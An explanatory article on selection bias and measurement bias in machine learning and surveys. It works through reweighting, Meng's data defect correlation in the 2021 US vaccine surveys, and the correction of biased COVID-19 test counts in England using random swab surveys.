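# Biased Samples and Measurements in Machine Learning and Epidemic Estimates

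## Samples, measurements and what a model learns from them

Selection bias and measurement bias are systematic errors in data. Selection bias arises when the chance of entering a dataset is related to the quantity being estimated. Measurement bias arises when the recorded value differs systematically from the quantity of interest, as when a bathroom scale reads two kilograms too heavy for everybody. Survey statisticians and epidemiologists worked on both errors long before machine learning became widespread. These errors matter in machine learning because a trained model reproduces the regularities in its examples, including those that come from how people collected the examples.

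The target population is the people or things that an estimate or a model should describe, such as all adults in a country or all the patients on whom hospitals will use a prediction tool. The sample is the part of that population for which records exist. The selection mechanism is the process that decides who or what enters the data, and statisticians write it as a probability of inclusion for each member of the population. In a random survey, the researcher sets those probabilities. More often they result from habits and decisions that nobody wrote down, such as who answers the phone, who lives near a teaching hospital, or, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, who could get a swab test. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to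 infection) in hospital patients. Its training data came from three healthcare systems. Hospitals across the United States then adopted it, and critics found that it performed poorly on the wider population.

### What the included records can teach

Let $x$ stand for the recorded features of a case, $y$ for the outcome, and $S = 1$ for the fact that the case entered the data. A predictor should learn $p(y \mid x)$, the frequency of each outcome among all cases in the target population with features $x$. The training algorithm never meets the cases with $S = 0$, though, so it fits the frequencies among the included cases, $p(y \mid x, S=1)$. Bayes' rule connects the two:

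$$p(y \mid x, S=1) = p(y \mid x) \times \frac{p(S=1 \mid x, y)}{p(S=1 \mid x)}$$

The fraction is the chance of inclusion for cases with features $x$ and outcome $y$, divided by the average chance for all cases with features $x$. Where it equals 1, the sample gives the correct frequency of $y$ for that $x$. Otherwise, the model learns the wrong frequency, and more records make its estimate of that wrong frequency more precise.

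*Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) used this notation to bring the problem from economics into machine learning, and classified selection by what $S$ depends on. If inclusion is unrelated to both features and outcome, the sample is a smaller version of the population. Statisticians treat the excluded records as missing data and call this case "missing completely at random".

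Inclusion may instead depend on recorded features and on nothing else relevant to the outcome. Statisticians call this "missing at random", a slightly misleading name because the sample can be very lopsided. The fraction still equals 1, because among cases with the same $x$ the outcome makes no difference to inclusion, so only the mix of $x$ values in the sample is wrong.

The hard case, "not missing at random", is inclusion that depends on the outcome itself even among cases with identical recorded features. This can happen directly, or through some unrecorded trait that affects both outcome and inclusion. The fraction then differs from 1. Zadrozny's conclusion is that nobody can learn the mapping from features to outcomes from such a sample alone. It would take a record of whatever drove the selection, for the excluded cases as well as the included ones. (There is a milder variant, in which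 inclusion depends on the outcome and not on the features at all. That only shifts the overall frequency of each outcome, and methods exist to shift it back.)

Which case a dataset falls under depends partly on what its collectors recorded. Suppose a model predicts the side effects of a treatment from the records of patients whom doctors chose to receive it. Zadrozny points out that $x$ must then include the variables the doctors used in choosing, even those with no direct effect on side effects.

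### Car owners in a town of 10,000

Suppose a town has 5,000 younger adults, 40% of whom own a car, and 5,000 older adults, 80% of whom do. In total, 6,000 adults, or 60%, own a car. A researcher who does not know this posts a questionnaire to everyone. The table shows who answers under two selection mechanisms. In one, 20% of the younger adults and 10% of the older adults reply. In the other, age has no effect, but 20% of owners and 10% of non-owners reply, perhaps because the questionnaire is about parking.

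| | Whole town | Replies when age decides | Replies when ownership decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger owners | 2,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Younger non-owners | 3,000 | 600 | 300 |
| Older owners | 4,000 | 400 | 800 |
| Older non-owners | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,600 |
| Share of owners, raw | 60% | 53% | 75% |
| Share of owners, reweighted by age | 60% | 60% | 73% |

When age determines who replies, the raw figure is too low because younger adults supply two thirds of the replies. The replies still give the correct ownership rate within each age group, 40% for younger adults and 80% for older ones. The researcher can therefore correct the estimate by reweighting, also called inverse-probability weighting, which requires only the number of younger and older adults in the town. Younger respondents each count five times because they had a one-in-five chance of replying,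 and older respondents count ten times because they had a one-in-ten chance. That gives 400 × 5 + 400 × 10 = 6,000 owners among 10,000 adults.

When the chance of replying depends on car ownership, weighting by age barely changes the estimate. The researcher sees replies from 14% of the younger adults and 18% of the older ones, weights accordingly, and gets 73%. This is too high because owners are overrepresented within each age group. Among the younger respondents, 57% own a car, compared with 40% of all younger adults, and among the older respondents 89% do, compared with 80% of all older adults. The formula above gives the same number for the younger group: 0.40 × 0.20 / 0.14 = 0.57. Weights of five for an owner and ten for a non-owner would give the correct 60%. But to calculate them the researcher must know what share of owners replied, which requires knowing how many owners there are,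 and the survey was meant to find that out. A vehicle register would provide that number.

Nothing in the 1,600 questionnaires reveals this. After reweighting, the sample matches the town's age structure perfectly under either mechanism.

### What reweighting requires

The arithmetic of the town generalises. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, give each training record the weight

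$$w = \frac{p(S=1)}{p(S=1 \mid x)}$$

If inclusion depends only on $x$, a case with features $x$ and outcome $y$ appears in the sample with probability $p(x,y) \times p(S=1 \mid x) / p(S=1)$. Multiplying this by $w$ gives $p(x,y)$, so a model's average weighted error on the biased sample equals, in expectation, its average error on the whole population. Where the features fall into a limited number of groups, an analyst can estimate the chance of inclusion by dividing the number of sampled cases in each group by the group's size in the population. This requires a list of the population's features but not its outcomes. Survey statisticians have used the same idea, known as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, since 1952.

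Reweighting can correct biased comparisons as well as biased averages. In their textbook *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2024) work through an invented trial in which 30 of 60 people eat wasabi with their meals for a year. Seventeen people die in each group, so wasabi has no effect. But many participants drop out, and dropping out is more common among those who eat wasabi and those with heart disease. Among those who remain, 4 of 9 wasabi eaters and 11 of 22 others die, a risk ratio of 0.89, so wasabi appears to reduce the risk of death. Only 4 of the 20 wasabi eaters with heart disease stayed to the end, so each of them is counted as five people. When all the remaining participants are weighted in this way, the risk ratio returns to 1.

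The method fails if some group had no chance of inclusion. If no older adult in the town had replied, weighting could not have made up for their absence. A tiny chance of inclusion is also a problem, because a few records with enormous weights then dominate the result and make the estimate unstable.

The larger difficulty is that the recorded features must cover everything that influences both inclusion and outcome. Hernán and Robins call this assumption untestable because investigators can never be sure they have recorded every such factor. Liu and colleagues describe the usual situation in medicine, where income, education and disability may all affect whether a patient appears in one hospital's records, but the national statistics available for comparison might have full records only for income and education. When selection depends on unobserved values, *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical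 Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) prescribes an explicit model of the selection process. This replaces one assumption with another, but the new one is stated openly.

Even when selection depends only on recorded features, a biased training set can make a model less accurate, and the size of the effect depends on the learning method. Zadrozny tested this on the Adult dataset, a public collection of US census records, by making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training data as older people. For logistic regression, which models $p(y \mid x)$ directly, the gap in error rate between biased and unbiased training shrank as the training set grew. The gap did not shrink for a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between classes by trading errors in one region against errors in another, and so favours regions with more training examples. For naive Bayes,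 which treats features as independent within each class, the error rate rose as more biased data was added.

### Bias and random error

Random error comes from chance in who is sampled, and it averages out as the sample grows. For a proportion $p$ estimated from $n$ people, its typical size is the standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so sampling a hundred times as many people makes it ten times smaller. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Under pure random sampling, such intervals contain the true proportion in 95% of repeated surveys.

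Bias from unequal reply rates does not shrink as the sample size $n$ grows. Suppose the town's car owners reply at twice the rate of everyone else, as before, and only the size of the town changes. With 100 adults there are 16 replies, and the interval around 75% runs from roughly 54% to 96%, which includes the true 60%. With 10,000 adults it runs from 73% to 77%. With a million adults there are 160,000 replies and the interval runs from 74.8% to 75.2%, so the researcher is extremely confident in a figure that is 15 points too high.

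In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected over two million postal ballots and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. Most of the ballots came from its own readers and from car and telephone owners, who were richer than most voters. George Gallup's organisation polled about 50,000 people and correctly predicted that Roosevelt would win.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, reproduced the effect with PRISM, a dataset of chatbot replies that people rated from 1 to 100. Because every reply has a rating, the true averages are known. Users rated the replies they preferred 81.7 on average and the others 54.1. Kawano and colleagues drew samples in which a preferred reply was about half as likely to appear as a rejected one, then analysed them as if they were random. Over 100 repetitions,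 the bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time. The selection was mild by ordinary standards. At the smallest sample size, 5% of all replies, the correlation between a reply's rating and its inclusion was only about 0.03, and the resulting bias was typical of an online panel that people join by choice.

### Measurement bias and the accuracy of a test

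Measurement bias can distort a dataset even when it includes everybody. Suppose all 10,000 adults in the town reply, but a tenth of the non-owners drive a company car and tick "yes". The survey result is then 6,400 owners, or 64%. Reweighting can't correct this, because every resident already counts once. Correcting the error requires a better question, or the true value for a subset of people.

Measurement error is worse when its size varies with something under study. Hernán and Robins give the example of asking people with and without dementia which drugs they used to take. Dementia impairs memory, so a difference in recall can look like a difference in drug use. The same problem arises in training data when the recorded outcome substitutes for the one that matters, such as the cost of a patient's care instead of how ill the patient is.

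Two numbers describe the error of a yes-or-no measurement such as a medical test. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, so a test with a sensitivity of 0.75 misses 25 of every 100 people who have the condition. Specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative, so a specificity of 0.75 means 25 false positives for every 100 people without it.

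Many models produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a "yes". Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, and the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off across all thresholds. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A model with an AUC of 0.84 ranks 84% of such pairs correctly.

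These figures are also estimated from samples, and selection can distort them. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 patients and a model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 0.75 and a true AUC of 0.84. The same model's AUC among cases with recorded outcomes was 0.68 when hard cases, those near its decision boundary, were more likely to be recorded, and 0.91 when easy cases were. Weighting each recorded case by the inverse of its chance of being recorded brought the AUC back to 0.84 both times.

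Selection on the outcome left sensitivity, specificity and AUC unchanged, because they don't depend on the proportion of people in the sample who have the condition. It distorted the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really have the condition. The true value was 0.75, but the estimate was 0.61 when people without the condition were over-represented and 0.86 when people with it were. The model's predicted risks also looked too high or too low, although they were correct. Weighting corrected these errors as well, but only because the simulation supplied the probabilities of inclusion.

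Corbin and colleagues also proposed a way to know those chances in practice. They considered a hospital model that advises doctors against ordering blood tests with predictable results. If doctors follow the advice, the records lack the easy cases, and in simulations the model's measured AUC fell short of the true value by up to 20%. They suggested withholding the advice at random in a small share of cases, such as 5%. Doctors still order the tests in those cases, each result counts twenty times, and the weighted AUC matches the true one.

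## US vaccine surveys of 2021 and the limits of sample size

A survey organisation can choose whom to invite, but it cannot make people answer, so it has to adjust its results for those who decline. In the first half of 2021, several organisations ran very large surveys in the United States to estimate how many adults had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Unusually, statisticians could check these estimates against an official record, because state and local offices reported the doses they gave to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency.

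### Three surveys and an official count

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, made that check for three online surveys that aimed to describe all US adults. The Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University ran the largest with Facebook, the US Census Bureau ran the Household Pulse survey, and the polling firm Ipsos ran a much smaller one for the news site Axios. The table compares their designs. Response rates for the two large surveys come from Andridge (2023), *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias*.

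| | Delphi-Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | About 250,000 a week | About 75,000 a wave | About 1,000 a wave |
| Recruitment | Random sample of active Facebook users, with an invitation in their news feed | Random sample of households, from the 81% of addresses with a known mobile number or email | Standing panel that Ipsos recruited by post from a list of addresses, lending tablets to people without internet |
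| Share of invited people who replied | 0.5–1.5% a day | 6.6–7.8% | About 50% of panel members |
| Weighting variables | Age, gender, state, some other attributes of Facebook users | Age, sex, state, education, race or ethnicity, household size | Age, gender, race, education, region, city or country, income, and party in some waves |
| Overestimate of first doses, mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

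The CDC's count also has errors, mostly because reports arrive late. Its first figure for a given day typically rose by about 5% over the following 40 days. Bradley and colleagues therefore used the revised series of 26 May and allowed for a further 5% error in either direction. With that allowance, the error is 14 to 20 percentage points for Delphi-Facebook, 11 to 17 for Household Pulse, and 1 to 7 for Axios-Ipsos.

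The 95% confidence intervals from Axios-Ipsos contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while those from Household Pulse missed it in almost every wave. The Delphi-Facebook intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the official figure.

### Error as a product of three terms

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, had already worked out how a huge sample can do this badly. Take a population of $N$ people, of whom $n$ reply. As before, $S$ is 1 for a person who replies and 0 for everyone else. Let $y$ be 1 for a vaccinated person and 0 otherwise, and let a bar stand for an average over the whole population. Then $\bar S$ is the fraction who reply, $f = n/N$, and the share of vaccinated people among the replies is $\overline{Sy}/\bar S$. The error of the survey is this share minus the true one:

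$$\bar y_n - \bar y = \frac{\overline{Sy} - \bar S \, \bar y}{\bar S} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S, y)}{f}$$

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of $S$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, and dividing it by $f$ leaves $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, which is the same as $\sqrt{(N-n)/n}$. So

$$\bar y_n - \bar y = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

Here $\rho$, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between replying and being vaccinated. The middle term shrinks as the sample covers more of the population. The last term, $\sigma$, is the standard deviation of the answers, which for a yes-or-no question is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and never exceeds 0.5.

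The identity follows from algebra and holds for any sample, random or not, provided the recorded answers are correct. In the town from the previous section, car owners replied at twice the rate of everyone else, and the raw survey overestimated car ownership by 15 points. The correlation between replying and owning a car was 0.134. Multiplying it by $\sqrt{8{,}400/1{,}600} = 2.29$ and by $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4} = 0.49$ gives 0.15, which matches the 15-point error.

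A simple random sample of $m$ people has an average squared error of about $\sigma^2/m$. Setting this equal to the squared error in the identity and solving for $m$ gives the bias-adjusted effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{N-n} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

For the town this comes to 11. Sixteen hundred replies were worth about as much as asking 11 people at random.

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. By a rough guess, all the polls in the last weeks before the vote together questioned up to 1% of the 231.6 million eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Data from a large election survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a poll and supporting Donald Trump. These figures give an effective sample size of $(1/99) \times (1/0.005^2)$, or about 400.

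A correlation of only 0.005 means that 0.95% of Trump's supporters answered, against 1.05% of other voters. If the race were exactly tied, the combined polls would put Trump at 47.5%. The usual formula for 2.3 million replies gives a margin of error below 0.07 points, so the interval would run from about 47.4% to 47.6%, well below the true 50%. A random sample of 400 has a margin of about five points.

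Simple random sampling avoids this because the correlation $\rho$ then differs from zero only by chance. Its typical size is $1/\sqrt{N}$, or about 0.00007 for the 2016 electorate. The $N$ in the identity then cancels, which is why a random sample of 1,000 works about as well for a large country as for a small one. When people decide whether to answer, $\rho$ need not shrink as the population grows. The error, measured in standard errors of a random sample of the same size, is $\rho\sqrt{N}$, or about 76 in the election example. Meng calls this the law of large populations.

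Meng also coined the phrase "big data paradox", which he summarized as "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves". The statistician Andrew Gelman disliked the name. Bradley and colleagues had written that small biases are "compounded" as samples grow, and Gelman (2021), in the blog post *unrepresentative big surveys*, objected that a smaller Delphi-Facebook survey would have been just as biased. Kuriwaki agreed, and said that bias compounds only in the sense that it makes up more of the total error as random error shrinks. The two sides agree on the mathematics, but Meng argued that the paradox lies in people's expectations, because error bars that leave out bias become more misleading as they narrow.

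Size does help if the sample covers most of the population. Meng's paper was prompted by the question of whether to trust a 1% survey with a 60% response rate or administrative records covering 80% of the population. By the identity, the records are more accurate unless their correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. If they cover only half the population, that threshold falls to about 13 times. A sample of 250,000 people is about 0.1% of US adults, which makes the middle term of the identity about 30.

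For the vaccine question, Bradley and colleagues estimated that a week of Delphi-Facebook data had an effective sample size of less than 10 in April 2021. This number expresses the survey's error as the size of a random sample that would typically have the same error. When about half of adults have had a first dose, $\sigma^2$ is 0.25, so an error of 17 points corresponds to a random sample of $0.25/0.17^2$, or about 9 people. By the same arithmetic, the 4.2-point error of Axios-Ipsos is typical of a random sample of about 140. Axios-Ipsos therefore also did worse than its size would suggest, although a single wave of 1,000 replies is too noisy to show by how much.

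### Weighting on race and education

All three organisations weighted their replies. Post-stratification reweights groups to match their known shares of the population, as with the two age groups in the town. With many variables the groups become too small, so the Census Bureau used a variant called raking. It adjusted the weights to match one set of population totals (education by age and sex in each state), then another (race or ethnicity by age and sex in each state), and repeated the process until the weights matched both sets.

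Weighting by education corrected a large imbalance. In the Household Pulse wave that ended on 29 March 2021, 14% of respondents had no more than a high-school education, against 39% of adults, and 26% had a postgraduate degree, against 11%. In the less educated group, 39% reported being vaccinated, against 67% of those with a postgraduate degree. Restoring the education groups to their true sizes lowers the estimate of vaccination by five or six percentage points. Even so, the weighted survey's state estimates for March were on average nine points above the CDC's figures.

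Delphi-Facebook did not weight on education or race. After weighting, adults with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of its sample, and Black adults made up 6% instead of 12%. This explains part of its larger error, but not why Household Pulse, which weighted on both, was wrong by nearly as much.

The explanation must lie within the groups or in the answers. Each Household Pulse respondent with a high-school education counted as nearly three people. This weighting is correct only if respondents were as likely to be vaccinated as similar people who did not reply, and more than 92% of the invited households did not reply. Andridge suggests that opponents of the vaccine were less willing to fill in a questionnaire about the pandemic, and people who distrust the government less willing to answer the Census Bureau. If so, inclusion depended on the outcome even among people of the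 same age, sex, race, education and state, as it did in the town when car ownership decided who replied.

Weighting on political party might have removed some of the bias, because party is correlated with both vaccination and willingness to answer surveys. But the Census Bureau is not allowed to ask about party, and there is no undisputed count of party supporters among all US adults. Bradley and colleagues also point to rural areas as a possible source of bias, because they had lower vaccination rates and less internet access, and neither large survey weighted on anything more local than the state. A weighting variable must appear both in the questionnaire and in reliable population statistics. Most of the methods in *nonprobsvy* (2025), a software package for analysing volunteer samples, have the same requirement.

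Bradley and colleagues tested how much the choice of weighting variables mattered by weighting the Axios-Ipsos replies from one wave in March by age and gender alone, roughly as Delphi-Facebook did. The estimate rose by one point, to two points above the CDC's figure. Delphi-Facebook's estimate for that period was 11 points too high. Dropping the 21 panel members who had no internet access of their own raised the Axios-Ipsos estimate by half a point. Both changes are much smaller than the gap between the surveys, so most of the gap must come from who agreed to take part, or from how the surveys asked the question.

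The stage at which people drop out may also matter. If the bias comes from refusals, the population in the law of large populations consists of the people invited. Axios-Ipsos invited about 2,000 people, so $\sqrt{N}$ is about 45. Household Pulse invited about a million households, so $\sqrt{N}$ is about 1,000. If the bias began earlier, with the fifth of addresses that had no phone number or email on file, the population is all 255 million adults and $\sqrt{N}$ is about 16,000. This comparison leaves out any bias in who joined the Ipsos panel.

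### The Delphi team's reply

The researchers who ran the Delphi-Facebook survey responded to an early draft of the Nature paper in September 2021. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) accepted that their vaccination figures were too high, but objected that the survey was meant to detect sudden rises in symptoms in each county within days. This takes tens of thousands of replies a day, and a bias that stays the same from week to week cancels out in comparisons between weeks.

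Their evidence on symptoms is good. For much of the pandemic, the share of respondents who knew someone ill in their community correlated strongly with reported cases across the states, though the correlation dipped in the winter of 2020–21. Vaccination is a harder test, because the official count can be used to check both comparisons between states and changes over time.

The Delphi-Facebook survey did better at comparing states than its national error would suggest. Kendall's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, with 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. Bradley and colleagues found that the correlation between the survey's ranking of the states and the CDC's rose from 0.31 in late March to 0.78 by mid-May. For Household Pulse, it rose from 0.26 to 0.74.

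Reinhart and Tibshirani attribute the poor March result to the difficulty of the task. State vaccination rates then ranged only from about 20% to 40%, so small errors changed the ranking. In their simulations, even a random national sample of 20,000 people reached a correlation of barely 0.5 for that date, and their survey did as well as a random sample of nearly 4,000. By the summer, the survey ranked the states about as accurately as a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000. The effective sample size of less than 10 therefore applies to the national percentage and is a poor guide to how well the survey ranked states.

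The claim about trends is weaker, as a model from Reinhart and Tibshirani's own paper shows. Suppose half the population is half as likely as the rest to get vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer the survey, and that willingness to answer never changes. Four fifths of the replies then come from the half more likely to get vaccinated, and the survey's estimate is always 1.2 times the true rate. The survey gives 18% when 15% of the population has had a dose and 72% when 60% has, so its error grows from 3 percentage points to 12.

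Reinhart and Tibshirani use this to show that $\rho$ can rise without a survey getting worse, and Bradley and colleagues accept the point. But the same model undermines the assumption that a fixed pattern of response gives a fixed bias. In the example, the survey shows a rise of 54 points when the true rise is 45. The real surveys behaved this way too, as their errors grew from a few points in January 2021 to 14 and 17 points in May.

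The Delphi team also reported high rank correlations over time within each state, mostly above 0.8. This is weak support, because the number of people who have had a first dose can only go up. Any survey whose figures rose steadily would score well, no matter how wrong the size of the rise was.

Bradley and colleagues extended the comparison to December 2021 in their contribution to Gelman's post. Both large surveys' estimates stopped rising in late July, while the CDC's count continued to climb and reached the survey estimates in late November. A comparison from that month alone would have made the surveys look accurate.

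Reinhart and Tibshirani's other main objection concerns measurement bias, because the identity assumes that people's answers are true. They imagine a perfectly random survey of a half-vaccinated population, with an interviewer so intimidating that everybody claims to have had the vaccine. The error is 50 points, and solving the identity for $\rho$ gives a large value even though selection played no part. Bradley and colleagues concede that $\rho$ calculated from a survey's total error cannot be interpreted as a correlation when answers are wrong. The effective sample size remains valid because it depends only on the total error.

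The two large surveys asked respondents directly whether they had received a vaccine. Axios-Ipsos instead asked whether they knew anyone who had, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. Unvaccinated people who were embarrassed to say so could still answer yes if a relative had been vaccinated. Reinhart and Tibshirani offer this only as a possibility, and Bradley and colleagues think the wording could also have pushed people towards misreporting. Nobody had put both versions to the same group of people, so it remains unknown how much of the 17 points came from selection bias and how much from measurement bias.

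### Estimating the bias without an official count

The CDC's figures made it possible to calculate $\rho$ for vaccination. Most surveys have no such benchmark, and $\rho$ cannot be calculated from the sample alone because everyone in it has $S = 1$. Without $\rho$, the identity cannot be used to find a survey's error, so in practice it is mostly useful in retrospect. Researchers have since tried three ways to make more use of the identity or work around it, and these require different outside information.

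Andridge's method needs only population statistics such as age, race and education. The analyst uses the survey replies to build a model that predicts vaccination from these variables, then compares the average prediction among respondents with the average for the whole population. The gap shows how far the sample leans towards the kinds of people who get vaccinated. How far to shift the estimate also depends on an assumption about why people reply, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. At 0, replying depends only on the recorded variables, and at 1 it depends on vaccination itself. If the predictions correlate at 0.4 with the underlying tendency to get vaccinated, the shift is 0.4 times the standardised gap when the number is 0 and 2.5 times when it is 1.

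The method gives a range instead of a single figure, and the range is very wide when the predictors are weak. Andridge found that, for the two large vaccine surveys, the method would have shown the direction of the bias and given useful bounds without the official count.

Elections reveal the true vote every few years, so a pollster can use the correlation from the last election to adjust the next poll. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied this to the 2024 US presidential election, using the Cooperative Election Study, which interviewed 60,000 adults. Its organisers matched respondents one by one to a representative set of US adults, but Trump's supporters were again under-represented. After adjustment for turnout, the average correlation across the states was −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in 2016.

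Chooi then put the 2016 correlation into the identity and subtracted the implied error from each state's 2024 figure. The correction used only information available before the vote, and it reduced the typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote from 13 points to 5. The study's own weights, which used the 2024 result, left an error of 9 points. The method worked because reluctance to answer had changed little in eight years, and Chooi warns that this may not hold at future elections.

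The paper also gives effective sample sizes of between 12 and 27 for every state, including 19 for the 4,222 respondents in Texas and 17 for the 88 in Wyoming. These figures match what the formula gives if every state has the same correlation, about 0.0044, and only the fraction of voters in the sample varies. They therefore describe the error in a typical state, not the actual error in each one.

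A small random sample is the most dependable source of outside information, and in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) measured how much bias it can correct. They treated the records of 1.5 million Californians from the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, as a complete population, 60.3% of whom had public health coverage such as Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. They repeatedly drew biased samples of about 74,000 people, in which a person's chance of being included depended mainly on income, and weighted by age, race and sex but not income. With bias typical of real online panels, $\rho$ was −0.029, the raw estimate was 6 points too low, and the 74,000 records were worth about 64 random ones. In the most extreme setting they were worth 7.

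The task was to estimate coverage in each of 281 local areas. A random sample of about 7,300 people, roughly 26 per area, gave a typical error of 5.7 points when combined with a statistical model. Adding the biased records, weighted by age, race and sex, lowered the error only to 5.4 points in the typical setting and raised it to 17 points in the extreme one.

When the random sample also recorded health coverage, the researchers could see that people with coverage were too rare in the biased sample and gave them more weight. The error fell to 2.4 points in the typical setting and 4 in the extreme one. The biased records were nearly worthless for estimating the statewide percentage, but they still improved the local estimates once the random sample had corrected them. In the extreme setting, however, the 95% intervals contained the truth only 77% of the time.

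## COVID-19 swab tests in England: estimating infections from the people who were tested

Researchers could check the vaccine surveys against an official count of doses, but nobody had a count of current infections, because many infected people had no symptoms and many who felt ill never took a test. Governments relied on PCR tests, which detect the virus's genetic material in a swab from the nose or throat. England ran these tests in two streams, Pillar 1 for hospital patients and health and care workers, and Pillar 2 for the wider public. Most people who took a test had some reason to think they were infected, such as a cough, a lost sense of smell or a call from a contact tracer. The chance of being tested therefore depended on whether a person was infected, and this kind of selection bias is hard to correct.

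England also swabbed random samples of its population during the same months, so researchers could measure how far the ordinary tests were off.

### Positivity and cases per head

Officials usually reported positivity, which is the share of tests that come back positive, and cases per head, which is the number of positive tests divided by the population. Suppose that 1,000 people in an area of 100,000 are infected, that 30% of them and 2% of everyone else take a test, and that every test result is correct.

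| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Share who take a test | 30% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Tests | 300 | 1,980 | 2,280 |

Positivity is 300 out of 2,280 people tested, or 13%, and cases per head are 300 out of 100,000, or 0.3%. Positivity is above the true prevalence of 1% because infected people are 15 times as likely as others to take a test, while cases per head are below it because 700 of the infected people never take one. True prevalence lies between the two figures whenever infected people are more likely to be tested, but a range from 0.3% to 13% is too wide to be much help in deciding whether to close restaurants.

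The correction is simple if the factor of 15 is known. The people who took a test include 300 infected for every 1,980 uninfected. Dividing the 300 by 15 gives 20 for every 1,980, or 1 for every 99, which is a prevalence of 1%. *A statistical model of COVID-19 testing in populations* (2021) derives a version of this formula that also allows for errors in the swabs. However, measuring the factor requires a random sample.

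### Random surveys and their local gaps

Two surveys in England invited randomly chosen people to take COVID-19 swab tests, whether or not they had symptoms. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) began its COVID-19 Infection Survey in April 2020. It picked private households at random and swabbed the same people repeatedly, leaving out care homes, student halls and hospital patients. The REACT study (Real-time Assessment of Community Transmission) drew a new random sample for each round from the National Health Service's register of patients.

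These surveys gave good estimates for the country and its regions, but the government also set restrictions locally, and the local samples were small. In three REACT rounds during the winter of 2020–21, the number of swabs per local authority ranged from 248 to 2,387. At a prevalence of 1%, a sample of 248 people contains two or three infected people on average, and about one sample in twelve contains none. The ordinary testing programme supplied between 1,117 and 42,458 tests per local authority over the same periods.

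In *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework* (2021), Nicholson, Lehmann and colleagues used REACT to measure the bias in the ordinary test data across a whole region, then removed that bias from the much larger local counts.

### Measuring the bias in a region and removing it in a town

Their method describes the bias with one number, the log odds ratio of taking a test:

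$$\delta = \log\left(\frac{\text{odds of taking a test if infected}}{\text{odds of taking a test if not infected}}\right)$$

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. In the example, the odds of being tested are 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 for an infected person and 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204 for anyone else. The first is 21 times the second, so δ, the natural logarithm of this ratio, is about 3.04. If infection did not affect who took a test, δ would be 0.

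A second number, $\nu$, is the log odds that an uninfected person takes a test. It reflects how many tests an area has and how keen people are to use them. Let $N$ be the area's population, $I$ the unknown number of infected people, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ the numbers of positive and negative tests. Nicholson and colleagues treat the two counts as separate draws:

$$P(n_+, n_- \mid I, \delta, \nu) = \mathrm{Bin}(n_+ \mid I,\, p_1) \times \mathrm{Bin}(n_- \mid N-I,\, p_0)$$

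$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = \nu+\delta, \qquad \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} = \nu$$

$\mathrm{Bin}(k \mid m, p)$ is the binomial probability of exactly $k$ successes in $m$ attempts, each with chance $p$. The first factor is the probability that $n_+$ of the infected people take a test, and the second is the probability that $n_-$ of the uninfected people do.

The tests give only two counts for three unknowns ($I$, δ and $\nu$), so they cannot determine the number of infections on their own. The same 300 positives could come from many infections with few of the infected taking a test, or from a few infections with nearly all of the infected taking one. The car owners in the town posed the same problem.

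The negative tests determine $\nu$ because almost everybody is uninfected when prevalence is low. In the example, 1,980 of the 100,000 people test negative, which is a share of 0.0198, or odds of 0.0202.

REACT provides an estimate of δ. Suppose the region around the example area has a million people, its laboratories report 3,000 positive and 19,800 negative tests in a week, and REACT finds 100 infections among 10,000 randomly chosen residents. This implies that 10,000 people in the region are infected, so 30% of infected people took a test, compared with 2% of everyone else. The resulting δ is 3.04, but REACT's random error makes it uncertain. The 95% interval for the share of people infected runs from 0.8% to 1.2%, and those limits give δ of about 3.4 and 2.8.

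To reduce this uncertainty, Nicholson and colleagues assume that δ changes gradually from week to week, so data from weeks with a REACT round help estimate δ in nearby weeks. The range of plausible values for δ is wider in weeks far from any survey.

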